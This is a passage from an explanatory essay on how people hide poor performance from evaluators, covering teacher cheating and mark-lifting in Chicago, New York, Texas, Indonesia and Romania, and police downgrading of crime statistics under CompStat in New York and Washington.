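Pupils may have tried less hard on the retest, since staff told them it would not affect them, but that should have lowered every group's scores. Large gains also tend to shrink on their own, yet classes with large gains and normal answer patterns kept all of their gains in reading and most in mathematics. The method had separated cheating teachers from outstanding ones, which the size of the gain alone could not do. The striking blocks of identical answers predicted the drops rather poorly, and a pattern of pupils getting hard questions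 right and easy ones wrong predicted them much better.

Jacob and Levitt think that in classes with suspicious answers but ordinary gains, weak teachers were covering up a bad year. Pupils in these classes had really gained only about half the usual amount in reading. This fits the simple model, in which hiding appeals most to people who can't fix the problem. But if cheating raised a class's scores and its gain still looked only ordinary, its pupils must have learned little. The low retest results therefore partly reflect how the researchers chose the group.

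Until then, Chicago's teachers had run almost no risk of being punished for cheating. The district already retested about 100 classes a year, but Jacob and Levitt knew of only one case in the previous decade in which it had disciplined anyone for cheating on this exam. Jacob and Levitt later reported that after the 2002 retest, the district investigated 29 classrooms and began disciplinary action against a number of teachers, principals and other staff. If teachers had cared only about scores and punishment, we would expect far more than 5% to have cheated in the earlier years. Most presumably had little to gain from cheating or disliked it too much to do it.

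### Near misses on New York's Regents exams

New York's high-school pupils have to pass Regents exams to graduate. During the 2000s, teachers at a pupil's own school marked them, including the essays. A pupil needed 65 out of 100 in each core subject for a standard diploma, and 55 for a lesser one that the state was phasing out. Schools also had to mark mathematics and science papers that scored between 60 and 64 a second time, so teachers knew which pupils had narrowly failed. Andrews (2016), in an article for Stanford's education school, reports that pupils were five times as likely to score 65 as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history.

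Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, fitted a smooth curve to the scores away from the pass marks and used it to predict how many exam papers would have scored near them without manipulation. Between 2004 and 2010, teachers raised the scores of an average of 44% of the papers in the range where they might do so, or about 6% of all core exams. For example, if the curve predicted 1,000 papers in that range, teachers had moved 440 of them up to the pass mark or just above it.

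The pattern resembles the gap just below zero in company earnings, but it has fewer innocent explanations. The state centrally marked New York's high-stakes tests for younger pupils, and those scores did not bunch at the pass mark. Teachers who were only correcting marking errors would have lowered some scores as well as raised others. In mathematics and science, almost all the extra papers scored exactly 55 or 65.

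In June 2010, teachers lifted between 62% and 73% of the papers near the 65 mark. Newspapers exposed the practice in February 2011, and in May the state told schools to stop re-marking papers. That June, teachers lifted between 13% and 17%. New York City then began sending papers to central sites, where teachers from other schools marked them. In June 2012, lifting fell to 0.4%, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in the schools that tried this, but stayed at 12% in schools that still marked their own papers. It disappeared after every school had switched in 2013. The ban therefore removed most of the lifting and outside marking removed the rest, though we can't tell whether outside marking would have been enough without the ban.

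The researchers couldn't trace the practice to pressure on schools, unlike in Chicago. Teachers had lifted 60% of near-miss papers in 2001 and 2002, before the federal law and the city's own school ratings took effect, and they lifted 42% in 2008 to 2010. Schools with poor ratings lifted papers about as often as schools with good ones. In a randomised experiment that paid schools up to $3,000 per staff member for meeting targets, teachers in the bonus schools lifted slightly fewer papers than teachers in the comparison schools. But the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of stronger rewards, because the bonus depended on the whole school's results and did not improve pupils' achievement either.

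The remaining explanation was that teachers wanted to help their pupils. Dee and colleagues argue that teachers were sparing pupils the consequences of narrowly failing, and that this had become normal in many schools. The habit belonged to particular groups of teachers. It persisted in departments that kept their staff, but there was little sign of it persisting where the staff had changed completely. Teachers were also less likely to raise near-miss scores for Black and Hispanic pupils or for pupils with poor behaviour records. The simple model can describe all this only if a pupil's success counts as part of the teacher's own payoff. An extra point on an essay is also easy for a teacher to give, because the mark is a matter of judgement.

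The researchers estimated the effect of lifted marks by comparing pupils near the pass mark with pupils safely above it, before and after the reforms. They estimate that a lifted mark raised a pupil's chance of graduating by 17 percentage points and lowered the chance of taking the courses for an advanced diploma by about 10 points, although the second figure is much less certain.

Of every 100 pupils who failed because teachers no longer lifted their marks, about 50 retook the exam, passed it and earned a normal diploma. Another 23 never passed but would have missed graduation anyway for other reasons. About 17 lost a diploma that a lifted mark would have given them. When teachers still lifted marks, pupils like these added about 1,000 graduates a year across the city. The remaining 10 studied more, passed and went on to advanced courses. A lifted mark would have hidden a weakness that these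 pupils could still fix.

### Gains that don't carry over to other tests

Central marking stops teachers from changing marks, but not from drilling students for the exam. Researchers measure drilling by comparing scores on the exam that counts with scores on another test of the same subject that nobody has prepared for.

In 1991, Daniel Koretz and colleagues studied a large district that had replaced its high-stakes test with a similar one. Third-grade mathematics scores fell by about half a school year when the new test arrived, then recovered over the next few years. When the researchers gave some pupils the old test again, their scores were about half a year lower than scores on it had been before the switch. Pupils seemed to know about as much mathematics as before, but their teachers had switched from preparing them for the old test to preparing them for the new one. *Educational Measurement*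 (2026) endorses Koretz and Laura Hamilton's later conclusion that evidence that a test works when the stakes are low isn't enough to justify using it to hold schools to account.

A much larger case is Texas, where scores on the state test, the TAAS, rose so fast during the 1990s that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Pupils had to pass the test to graduate, and the results affected teachers' evaluations and sometimes their pay. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared these scores with Texan results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which carries no stakes and is usually administered by outsiders. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the ethnic group, but by only about 0.13 to 0.15 on the national one, which was about the same as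 the gain across the country.

The gap between white and Black pupils also shrank on the state test while growing slightly on the national test, and it ended up about half as large on the state test. Klein and colleagues suggest that schools with many poor and minority pupils may have drilled them hardest. Drilling was easy because the state published the questions each year and the next year's were much the same.

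Some of the difference could have other causes. Pupils may try less hard when a test doesn't count, although that should affect every year about equally and so not change the trend. The two tests also covered somewhat different material, and the mathematics comparisons used different years. Teachers gave the state test to their own pupils, so cheating may explain part of the difference. The comparison measures how much of a gain fails to carry over to the other test, whatever the reason.

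Some of the gains on the state test did carry over to the national test. In fourth-grade mathematics, Texan pupils gained 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations on the national test between 1992 and 1996, well above the national trend, though less than they gained on the state test. Another team at the same research organisation, RAND, had praised the state's national results shortly before. The two reports addressed different questions, although Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* presents them as in direct conflict. The earlier team found that Texan pupils did well compared with similar pupils elsewhere, which can be true even if scores on the state test greatly overstated how fast they were improving.

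Texas was not unusual. Jacob's *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* found considerable score inflation in several states with quite different tests. He had also studied Chicago, where scores rose substantially after the 1996 reforms. His *High Stakes in Chicago*, in Education Next, explains that he used data on individual pupils to adjust for changes in who attended the schools. His full 2005 study found that the rise outpaced both Chicago's earlier trend and results in comparable cities. But younger pupils did no better on a separate state exam without stakes, and an analysis of individual questions suggested that test-specific skills and greater effort during the exam contributed to the rise. Teachers had also shifted time away from science and social studies, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts when only some subjects are rewarded.

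### Leaving weak pupils out

Schools can also raise an average by changing who takes the test. Julie Cullen and Randall Reback examined exemptions in Texas, where a school's rating in the 1990s depended on the pass rates of separate ethnic and income groups. A school therefore had most to gain from exempting pupils in whichever group was holding its rating down. The pattern of exemptions moderately matched this incentive.

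In Florida, David Figlio and Lawrence Getzler followed individual pupils before and after the state introduced its test. Schools became more likely to reclassify poor and previously low-scoring pupils as disabled, which could take them out of the ratings. The change was greatest in poor schools close to missing the state's standards. A need for extra support would not explain that pattern, though some of these pupils may have needed it. Jacob and Levitt note that Figlio also found schools were especially likely to suspend disruptive pupils during the testing period.

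Excluding pupils can also distort scores on an outside test. Klein and colleagues cite evidence that Texas was leaving more pupils with disabilities out of testing while the rest of the country was leaving out fewer. More Texan pupils were also dropping out or repeating a year. Even the modest Texan gains on the national test may therefore be inflated.

### When pressure improved learning

Two randomised trials of bonuses for teachers reached different results. In Kenya, Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer studied a programme that gave teachers prizes for their school's exam results and penalised schools for pupils who did not sit the exams. The penalty led more of the enrolled pupils to take them. Scores rose on the exams that counted towards the prizes but not on others. Because the penalty discouraged excluding pupils, teachers turned to drilling them in extra exam preparation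 sessions, but they did not come to school more often or set more homework.

In the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman tested bonuses for teachers based on how much pupils' average scores improved. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in language than pupils in comparison schools. They also did better in science and social studies, which earned no bonus, and on unfamiliar questions that required them to understand the material. Teachers were absent as often as before, but reported giving more homework and extra lessons.

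The design of the exam may explain part of the contrast. Drilling raises scores less when a test includes unfamiliar questions, so a teacher who wants the bonus has more reason to teach the subject. The rewards also differed, since Kenyan schools competed for prizes that their teachers shared, while some Indian teachers earned bonuses for their own pupils' progress. Shared rewards can't be the whole explanation, because group bonuses also raised scores in India. The two trials took place in different school systems with different exams, so comparing them can't show which feature mattered.

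Texas offers a closer comparison, between schools under the same law and the same test. In a study published in 2016, David Deming, Sarah Cohodes, Jennifer Jennings and Christopher Jencks followed pupils from the 1990s into adulthood. The state raised its required pass rates over the decade, so the researchers could compare year groups at the same high school that faced different degrees of pressure. When a school risked the lowest rating, its pupils scored higher. Years later, they were more likely to have finished a four-year degree, and they earned more at 25. Drilling alone is unlikely to have produced those later gains. When a school was close to earning a better rating, its pupils did not benefit overall, and its low scorers ended up with less education and lower earnings. Those schools had placed more of their low scorers in special education, where their results didn't count.

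The arithmetic of pass rates may be part of the reason. Suppose two schools with 100 pupils each are both ten passes short of their target. One has 40 passes and needs a rate of 50%, so it must either get ten more pupils through or exempt 20 of those who fail. The other has 70 passes and needs 80%, so it must either get ten more through or exempt only 13, since 70 out of 87 is just over 80%. The pupils who fail at the second school are also likely to be harder to teach, so it has more reason than the first to exempt pupils instead of teaching them.

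## Indonesia's computer-based exams: scores once cheating was blocked

After New York stopped teachers from raising marks, a few of the pupils who then failed went on to study more and pass. Indonesia blocked far more ways to get a false score, in a national exam taken by millions, so its experience is a larger test of whether people start to fix a problem once they can no longer hide it.

### How answers spread on paper exams

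At the end of junior secondary school, Indonesian pupils sat multiple-choice exams in Indonesian, English, mathematics and science. Their scores largely decided which senior secondary school would take them. According to *Using technology to prevent fraud in high stakes national school examinations* (Berkhout, Pradhan and colleagues, 2024), pupils cheated by copying from each other or using answer keys, which they bought illegally or got from a teacher. The paper also reports stories of teachers correcting answer sheets before sending them for scanning. Conference slides from the same team, *How big is the problem?* (2019), also list printing companies as a source of leaks.

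Hardly anyone involved had a reason to object to the cheating. High marks got pupils into better schools, and local governments pressed principals and teachers for good results for prestige, although no law held schools accountable for their scores. Pupils who worked honestly ranked below those who cheated. RISE Indonesia's *How Computers Helped Indonesia Move From a Cheating Culture* (2020) recounts that when a mother exposed a teacher who promoted cheating, other parents called the mother a disgrace to the school, so r in the simple model was negative for her.

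The education ministry first tried to make copying harder by raising the number of exam versions in a room from two to five in 2011, and to 20 in 2013. In 2015 it also began calculating an "integrity index" from 0 to 100 for every school. The algorithm looked for suspicious answer patterns much like those in Chicago, and officials then checked the results against the school's earlier scores and other evidence of its quality. A third of schools had an index below 70, which the ministry considered sufficient evidence of cheating, and the schools with the lowest index tended to have the highest exam scores.

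The ministry shared the index with district governments but attached no penalty to it. A year later, the index had changed by less than 10 points at 74% of schools. The simple model predicts this, because detection deters hiding only if the agent loses the reward, and these schools kept their scores.

### What the computers changed

Computer-based testing also began in 2015. A central server drew each pupil's questions from a bank of 30,000 per subject, so neighbours had different questions in a different order, and copying or using an answer key no longer helped. The software marked the exam and sent the encrypted answers straight to the ministry, so teachers had no chance to correct them. In the simple model, this raises c, the effort of hiding, without the ministry having to catch anyone. Paper exams drew on the same question bank, and teachers from other schools supervised both kinds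 of exam.

Only 40 junior secondary schools took part in the first year. From 2016, schools could apply if they had computers, internet access and reliable electricity, or could borrow a neighbour's computers. By 2019, 78% of schools (43,841) had switched.

Because schools switched to computers in different years, Berkhout and colleagues could compare the change in scores at schools that switched with the change at schools that still used paper in 2019. Suppose a school's score falls from 60 to 50 when it switches, while scores at paper schools fall from 60 to 57 because that year's exam is harder. The method attributes 7 points of the school's 10-point drop to the switch.

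On average, the switch lowered a school's score by 6.3 points out of 100 in the first year. That is 0.5 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the national distribution to about the 31st percentile. Scores fell more in mathematics than in Indonesian or English, which pupils found easier. They also fell more at schools suspected of cheating. Among schools with a computer lab that switched in 2017, those with an index below 70 lost 12.3 points and the others lost 6.8. For the 2019 group, the losses were 6.8 and 2.1 points.

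The working paper, *From Cheating to Learning* (Berkhout, Pradhan and colleagues, 2020), estimated the fall at 0.4 standard deviations. The published version measures from two years before each school's switch, because scores had already dropped by 1.7 points in the last year of paper exams, perhaps as schools cut back on cheating in advance. Measured from that last year, the fall would be about 4.6 points, or just under 0.4 standard deviations. A different starting year could therefore explain the gap between the two versions' estimates, although other changes in the analysis may have contributed.

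### Other explanations for the fall

Pupils might have done worse because they weren't used to computers. To test this, Berkhout and colleagues split schools by their integrity index and by whether they had a computer lab in 2015. Their estimates implied that scores at these schools fell by 6.6 points on average. If schools without labs had lost only as much as similar schools with labs, the average fall would have been 5.8 points. If schools with a suspect integrity index had lost only as much as the others, it would have been 3.4. By this calculation, cheating accounts for 3.2 points of the fall and lack of computers for 0.8.

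That leaves more than 2 points that neither factor explains. Some of this may be cheating that the index missed, since a school that scored above 70 on it could still have cheated. Some may also come from taking the exam on a screen, which could have affected all pupils, even those whose school had a lab.

An Indian experiment gives a cleaner answer because tablets were assigned to schools at random. *Improving Administrative Data at Scale* (Singh, 2024) reports the results, and the longer working paper, *Myths of Official Measurement* (Singh, 2020), gives the details. In February 2019, 768 schools in one district of Andhra Pradesh gave their fourth-grade pupils a paper test, and 1,694 schools gave the same test on tablets. Within two weeks, Singh's team retested pupils at 117 of these schools on paper, with outside supervisors.

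Pupils in the paper group had scored 16 to 20 percentage points higher on the official test than on the retest. In the tablet group, official scores were 2 to 4 points lower than on the retest, which could be due to chance. Unfamiliar devices therefore lowered even young children's scores by only a few points. An algorithm that looked for suspicious answers flagged 38% to 43% of classrooms in the paper group and 2% to 5% in the tablet group. The tablets themselves may not explain the whole difference between the groups, since an official had to bring them to the school and so was present during the test.

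Singh also studied a test in another state, Madhya Pradesh, that had no bearing on teachers' pay or promotion, and found that cheating had roughly doubled the share of correct answers. One teacher there said that the school had reported all its pupils as grade A, and that if it now admitted they were at grade C, someone from the administration would come "with a stick" to ask why. Past hiding had made it harder to report honestly, as it does when a company has borrowed earnings from the next quarter.

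Schools chose when to switch to computer-based exams, and the first to switch had better results, higher integrity and more computers. Berkhout and colleagues therefore left out the schools that switched in 2015 and 2016. Before the later groups switched, their scores had followed almost the same trend as those of schools still using paper exams. The results also held when the researchers compared schools with similar characteristics and when they allowed each district its own trend. The number of pupils sitting the exam didn't change, so schools do not appear to have kept weak pupils away.

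The stakes also changed in 2015, when the exam stopped determining who graduated. But this change applied to every school at once, and the comparisons start from 2015 or later. Admission to senior secondary school still depended on the scores, whether pupils took the exam on paper or on a computer.

### The apparent recovery

The 2020 version of the study reported that scores rebounded within two years of the switch. According to RISE Indonesia's summary, the loss among schools that already had computer labs shrank from 8.9 points in the first year to 3.9 in the third. Because cheating was now virtually impossible, RISE Indonesia concluded that pupils and teachers must have put more effort into learning. The published version no longer finds a recovery, and the reason involves the schools that stayed on paper.

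Schools that still used paper exams also cheated less as other schools in their district switched to computers. For every 10-percentage-point increase in computer-based testing in a district, the integrity index of its paper schools rose by about one point. The rise was concentrated in districts where at least half the schools had been suspect, and it occurred only when schools that had cheated switched. Exam scores also fell at suspect schools still using paper.

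Answer keys were probably harder to get once fewer people wanted them. Teachers from computer schools supervised exams at paper schools, and they may have become stricter because their own pupils could no longer compete with pupils who cheated. Hwa adds in *Combatting Cheating* that people find it easier to excuse cheating when everyone around them does it, so each school that stopped weakened the excuse a little. Berkhout and colleagues did not have the data to separate these mechanisms.

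Falling scores at paper schools can make the switching schools appear to recover when they haven't. Suppose all schools start at 60, and those that switch drop to 50 and stay there. In the first year, the paper schools still average 60, so the estimated effect is −10. By the third year, cheating has become harder at the paper schools too and they average 56, so the estimated effect is −6. The switching schools seem to have regained 4 points, though their pupils know no more than before.

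When the researchers corrected for this, the effect of computer-based testing no longer shrank over time for any group of schools. The correction is uncertain, because across all paper schools the link between scores and the spread of computers was weak. The published study therefore removes the main evidence that students learned more, but it doesn't prove that none did.

The spread of scores gives one remaining hint of learning. At schools that switched to computer-based exams in 2017, scores became more spread out in the first year, as one would expect if cheating had helped weak pupils most. The extra spread disappeared the next year, which could mean that weaker pupils were catching up. The researchers advise caution because the trends at these schools had matched those at schools using paper exams only since 2013.

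New ways of cheating could also have pushed scores back up without any learning. Berkhout and colleagues infer from the lasting fall in scores that nobody found a method that worked on a large scale, and they note that there were few reports of cheating on the computer exams. They couldn't check this with the integrity index because the ministry couldn't calculate it for schools that used computers. Attempts to cheat on national tests continue. By November 2026, the ministry had logged 377 suspected violations, 14 of them serious, in two rounds of its current test for upper-secondary pupils (Nugraha, 2026, *Ada 377 Pelanggaran Selama TKA SMA/SMK, 14 Masuk Kategori Berat*). This count doesn't measure how much the violations raised scores.

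### Cameras and penalties in Romania

Romania kept its school-leaving exam, the Baccalaureate, on paper and tried to catch the cheats. *Fighting Corruption in Education* (Borcan, Lindahl and Mitrut, 2017) describes two kinds of bribe. Pupils commonly pooled money before the exam to bribe supervisors to ignore cheating or help with it. Richer families could also pay examiners privately to raise a mark or swap a paper. After a scandal over identical answers in 2010, prosecutors brought many teachers to trial. From 2011, teachers who took bribes risked dismissal or prison, and pupils caught cheating could not retake the exam for at least a year. That summer, 25 of the 42 counties also installed cameras in exam centres, and the rest followed in 2012.

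The pass rate fell from 81% in 2009 to 48% in 2011, partly because the ministry stopped counting some very easy components in 2010. The researchers compared counties with and without cameras and estimated that cameras alone lowered a pupil's chance of passing by 9.5 percentage points. Scores on an oral Romanian exam, which covered the same subject but no longer counted towards the result, did not fall. Counties without cameras were poorer on average, so the comparison relies on adjustments for differences between counties and their earlier trends.

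Romanian scores fell sharply in 2011 even where there were no cameras, which suggests that the threat of punishment was effective on its own. Threats had less effect in neighbouring Moldova, where the pass rate slipped from above 90% to 88% after the country announced penalties in 2012, then dropped to 68% when it added cameras in 2013. Moldova had not had a wave of trials like Romania's, so its threats were probably less believable. In the simple model, the expected loss from detection is d(1 + F), where d is the chance of detection and F is the fine. With a fine of 4, the agent's expected loss from hiding is 0.25 if the chance of detection is 5%, and 2 if it is 40%.

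Cameras lowered poor pupils' chance of passing by 14.3 percentage points, compared with 8.1 for other pupils, although Borcan and colleagues had expected poor pupils to gain from the campaign because bribes cost money. The gap remained among pupils with similar middle-school marks. At one elite university, admitted students from counties with cameras were also less likely to be poor. The best explanation is that everyone in the room had benefited from the pooled bribes, including those who paid nothing. Cameras ended that shared benefit but couldn't record a private payment to an examiner, so some richer pupils may still have bought marks.

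Cheating on the Indonesian paper exams had hidden a similar gap. In 2015, schools in the poorest fifth of districts scored only half a point below those in the richest fifth. In the first computer exams, they scored 6.2 points below. Because poor districts had looked almost as successful as rich ones, the government had little reason to send them extra help.

### When effort moves to fixing

There is little sign that pupils in Romania studied more once cheating was blocked. Household surveys showed no increase in private tutoring. Average scores rose slightly in 2012 in the counties that had installed cameras first, possibly because pupils worked harder. But about 20% fewer pupils entered the exam that year, and if weaker pupils stayed away, the average would have risen anyway.

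Cameras have produced real improvement in a different setting. Borcan and colleagues cite an experiment by Esther Duflo, Rema Hanna and Stephen Ryan, in which tamper-proof cameras recorded teachers' attendance and their pay depended on it. Absence fell. The cameras made attendance hard to fake, and teachers could easily earn the money honestly by turning up, so s in the simple model was close to 1.

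Raising a whole school's mathematics scores is much harder. A teacher may not know how to do it, and pupils who are years behind may not catch up before the exam. Even the Indonesian pupils who sat the exam in 2019 had started junior secondary school in 2016, before most schools switched to computer-based exams, and the government abolished the exam in 2020. Three years may have been too short for better teaching to raise scores. On this evidence, preventing people from hiding a problem makes them fix it when they can and when fixing it earns a reward. Otherwise the problem remains, and the main effect is that the evaluator can see it more accurately.

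## Crime figures recorded by the police they judge

Indonesia's education ministry made cheating harder by taking control of exam records away from schools. Governments can't easily do the same with crime records, because the officers who attend an incident also write the record of it. Their superiors, mayors and voters then judge them by the totals. This is similar to a school marking its own exams, except that an outsider can re-mark an essay more easily than check whether a burglary was recorded correctly.

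A commander whose district has too many robberies can try to prevent some of them. That is hard, and crime also rises and falls for reasons no commander controls, so s in the simple model is low. The commander can also reclassify an offence, which takes a few seconds.

### How an incident becomes a statistic

A burglary appears in the crime figures only if several people act. The victim has to call the police, and an operator has to log the call. An officer then goes to the house, decides whether a crime took place, writes a report and classifies the offence. A supervisor approves the report. Detectives may later find that the offence was a different one, or that no crime took place.

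An incident reported to the police can drop out of the count in several ways. The officer may take no report, perhaps after discouraging the victim from making one. The officer or a supervisor may record a lesser offence, such as trespassing instead of burglary. Or the department may declare the case *unfounded*, meaning it has concluded that no crime occurred. If 1,000 people report serious assaults, and the police take no report in 50 cases, record 100 as minor assaults and declare 30 unfounded, the published figure for serious assaults is 820.

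Each of these decisions is sometimes correct. People report lost phones as stolen, and a video can contradict a witness. The paperwork for a hidden crime therefore looks like ordinary police work, and victims, who could dispute it, rarely see how the police classified their case.

Misclassifying crimes can also hide a pattern from the police themselves. *Metrics Management and Bureaucratic Accountability* (Eckhouse, 2020) describes a string of sexual assaults in one New York neighbourhood in 2002. Officers were under pressure to show weekly reductions in crime, and they recorded the assaults as trespassing and other minor offences. Over two months the attacker grew bolder, and nobody connected the cases until he confessed and a detective went back through the precinct's complaints.

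### CompStat

The pressure for weekly reductions came from CompStat, a management system that New York's police commissioner, William Bratton, introduced in 1994. The department mapped recent crimes by precinct and used the data to find patterns, set targets and decide where to send officers. Precinct commanders had to explain their figures at frequent, often combative meetings with the city's top police officials. The mayor monitored the chief, the chief monitored the commanders, and the commanders monitored the officers on patrol.

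CompStat addressed the problem that police officers work mostly unobserved. New York's officers had a slang word, "cooping", for sleeping on duty. The system gave commanders a reason to know where crime was happening and act on it. Other American departments adopted it over the next two decades, and versions spread to schools and city administration.

In 2008, the criminologists John Eterno, a retired New York police captain, and Eli Silverman surveyed retired commanders ranked captain or above and received 491 replies. More than 100 of those who had served under CompStat said the pressure to reduce crime had led to unethical changes in crime reports. The department objected that the survey was anonymous and did not establish how often such changes happened or whether the respondents had seen them personally. Several commanders could also have had the same notorious case in mind, and fewer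 than half of those approached had replied. These are fair objections to using the survey to measure how many reports were false, but they do less to explain why so many senior officers thought the practice existed.

The law professor Franklin Zimring compared New York's police figures with two sources from outside the department, health records of homicides and insurance claims for stolen cars. Both showed much the same long decline. Some commanders may well have understated crime, but the city's large fall in crime since 1990 was real.

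### Why a dedicated officer might chase the numbers

In Eckhouse's model, monitoring can distort police work even when officers want what the public wants. An officer chooses between shirking, *guaranteed work* and *long-term work*. Guaranteed work, such as arresting people for carrying drugs, reliably gives the officer something to show. Long-term work, such as a complicated investigation or winning a neighbourhood's trust, succeeds with probability p and otherwise leaves nothing to show. A supervisor, who can't tell a stalled investigation from shirking, checks on the officer with probability m and imposes a penalty z if there are no results.

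If the three activities are worth S, G and L to an officer whom nobody is watching, monitoring changes their payoffs to:

- shirking: S − mz
- guaranteed work: G
- long-term work: L − (1 − p)mz

More monitoring makes shirking less attractive, as intended. It also makes long-term work less attractive, though more slowly, and does not change how attractive guaranteed work is.

Suppose a dedicated officer values an investigation at 6, minor arrests at 5 and a nap at 4. Without monitoring, this officer investigates. If the expected penalty for having nothing to show, mz, is 3 and investigations fail half the time, an investigation is worth only 6 − 1.5 = 4.5, so the officer makes minor arrests instead.

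The supervisor could leave this officer alone, but another officer in the same precinct values a nap at 5, an investigation at 4.5 and arrests at 3. An expected penalty between 1 and 2 gets both officers to investigate. If investigations succeed only one time in five, no penalty gets both to investigate. The first officer switches to arrests when the penalty reaches 1.25, and the second naps until it reaches 2 and then switches to arrests too. Monitoring works worst for work with the most uncertain results, which includes much important police work.

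In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the builder neglects detail because the owner can't measure it. Eckhouse's officers neglect investigations even though the supervisor would recognise and value a solved case, because they can't count on solving one before the next meeting.

Minor arrests are score-specific effort. Eckhouse also treats falsifying data as a kind of guaranteed work, because it is certain to improve the figures on time. It is usually punished only after a large investigation by journalists or the government, long after the meeting where the commander needed better numbers.

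### Unfounded rapes as a trace of manipulation

Researchers normally see only the altered figures. If an officer records a robbery as a theft, national data contain one more theft, with nothing to mark it as suspicious. Eckhouse found an exception in Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) data, which include the number of cases each department declares unfounded. The mistaken belief that women often invent rapes gives police an excuse for dismissing rape reports, and they have no such excuse for other serious crimes. If departments start dismissing more rape reports when they adopt CompStat, but not more reports of other crimes, manipulation is a likely explanation.

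The method allows for some reports being really unfounded, but assumes that their share does not jump when a department adopts CompStat. Eckhouse collected adoption dates for large American cities and compared each city before and after adoption, accounting for nationwide changes from year to year. The main analysis covered 47 departments from 1990 to 2013.

On average, departments declared 6.8% of reported rapes unfounded, meaning they decided the rapes had not happened. Adopting CompStat was associated with an increase of 1.6 to 2.0 percentage points, or 16 to 20 more unfounded reports per 1,000, depending on whether the estimate adjusted for population changes.

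CompStat might simply have led departments to keep better records, so Eckhouse repeated the test with car theft and murder. Some car owners file false theft reports to claim insurance, and better record-keeping should have uncovered more of them. The share of unfounded car thefts rose by 0.3 to 0.5 points and the share of unfounded murders fell by 0.6 to 0.7 points. Neither change was statistically significant. The comparison would be more convincing if these estimates were closer to zero, but both are much smaller than the estimate for rape, and the murder estimate has the opposite sign.

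A change that affected only rape cases, such as a new sex-crimes unit introduced alongside CompStat, could still bias the test. Cities also chose when to adopt the system, but Eckhouse found no sign of an unusual crime trend beforehand, and press reports from most cities described the adoption as routine modernisation. On the other hand, the test misses every crime that police downgraded or never recorded, so total manipulation was probably much larger than the test detected.

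Outside New York, adopting CompStat was associated with about 3,500 more arrests per city each year for minor offences such as drug possession, vandalism and disorderly conduct, equal to about 12% of such arrests in a typical city. Recorded serious crime didn't fall. Manipulation is unlikely to explain this, because it would have made recorded crime fall even if actual crime had not. Departments reported solving a larger share of serious crimes, but for rape, over half of the improvement came from dismissing more cases as unfounded.

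### Washington's nine published offences

Washington's Metropolitan Police Department began adopting parts of CompStat in 2002. Each day it publishes counts for nine categories of offence, including homicide, robbery, burglary and assault with a dangerous weapon. If an incident involves several offences, the department counts only the most serious. The daily figures omit any offence outside the nine categories, however serious.

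By these figures, violent crime fell 35% in 2024, after a steep rise the year before. In May 2025 the department placed a district commander, Michael Pulliam, on leave over suspicious changes to crime data, which he denied making. The head of the police union alleged that when officers went to a serious crime, a lieutenant or captain would come and tell them to report a lesser one. WUSA9, a local television station, had earlier obtained internal reports and emails from two officers who alleged that supervisors were ordering such downgrades.

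In August 2025, President Trump declared a crime emergency in Washington, D.C., took temporary control of its police and accused them of publishing false statistics. From then on, the dispute over the figures' accuracy was also about whether the federal intervention had been justified.

Investigators for the House of Representatives' oversight committee interviewed eight current and former district commanders. The committee's Republican majority staff published its version of their evidence in December as *Leadership Breakdown* (House Oversight Committee Majority Staff, 2025). One commander described a shooting in which the bullet hit nobody. The commander had reported it to a superior as an assault with a dangerous weapon, one of the nine categories. The superior replied that it sounded like "endangerment with a firearm", which is not one of them. The commander asked whether that was a question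 or an instruction and was told it was an instruction.

Another commander, after taking over a district, noticed that officers had recorded some burglary calls as unlawful entry and theft. In a typical report, a resident came home to an open door and a missing television. Those charges were technically accurate, but the proper charge was burglary, and using them made the district's burglary figure look better.

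The commanders also testified about the police chief, Pamela Smith, who had announced her resignation a few days before the report came out. They had to account for crime in their districts at briefings five days a week, where Smith criticised them in front of colleagues if crime rose in the published categories. One commander was blamed so thoroughly for a run of robberies that it felt like being accused of committing them: "I swear I did not commit them." Another recalled Smith saying she would rather an official who had no good answer "make something up". Commanders believed that bad figures could get them transferred.

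According to the same testimony, Smith required commanders to tell their superiors about any crime in the published categories before officers classified it. Superiors could then change the offence over the telephone before anyone wrote a report, so a later audit of edited reports would not find the change.

### The same commanders, quoted the other way

Five days later, the House Oversight Committee's Democratic staff published their own account of the interviews, *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025). It quotes the same eight commanders, all of whom said crime had fallen a great deal since 2023. Several said the daily figures gave an accurate picture and that they had felt no pressure to downgrade offences. They also described honest reasons for changing a classification, such as new video or a witness taking back a statement.

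The two staffs disagree most sharply over the new offences. Washington's council created some of these, including endangerment with a firearm, to fill gaps between serious and minor charges. If police would previously have recorded a shot that missed as an assault with a dangerous weapon, the new offence lowers the published figures. But one commander thought most such cases would previously have been recorded as unlawful discharge of a firearm, a lesser offence. If so, the new offence allowed a heavier charge without lowering the published figures.

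One commander argued that hiding crimes would be foolish, because the chief would then send officers to some other district. The simple model leaves out this incentive for accuracy. The same commander had found the burglaries recorded as unlawful entry, which is consistent with the argument, since a commander can want accurate figures and still take over a district where others had been making them look better.

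Neither staff report is conclusive. Both staffs chose short passages from transcripts that the majority had not released in full, and both had a political reason for their choices. The majority report has the more specific evidence, because a commander who describes being told to change a particular offence has direct knowledge of that case, while one who never received such an instruction can't rule out that others did. But a few incidents can't establish how much of the city's crime is missing from the figures.

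Fox 5 DC's *MPD crime data reportedly skewed amid 'culture of coercive fear'* describes another inquiry, which looked at the records themselves. This draft Justice Department report of 10 December concluded that the statistics were probably inaccurate, partly because of deliberate downgrading. The Democratic staff point out that the leaked draft identified few errors in the assaults at issue. It listed ten aggravated assaults that should have been classified as assaults with a dangerous weapon, and six misclassified cases of endangerment with a firearm, none of which belonged in that category.

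Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney for Washington and a Trump appointee, said police had misclassified "a significant number" of reports, but she brought no criminal charges, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pirro says MPD statistics were manipulated but decides against pursuing charges*. Her office had reviewed almost 6,000 reports and interviewed more than 50 witnesses.

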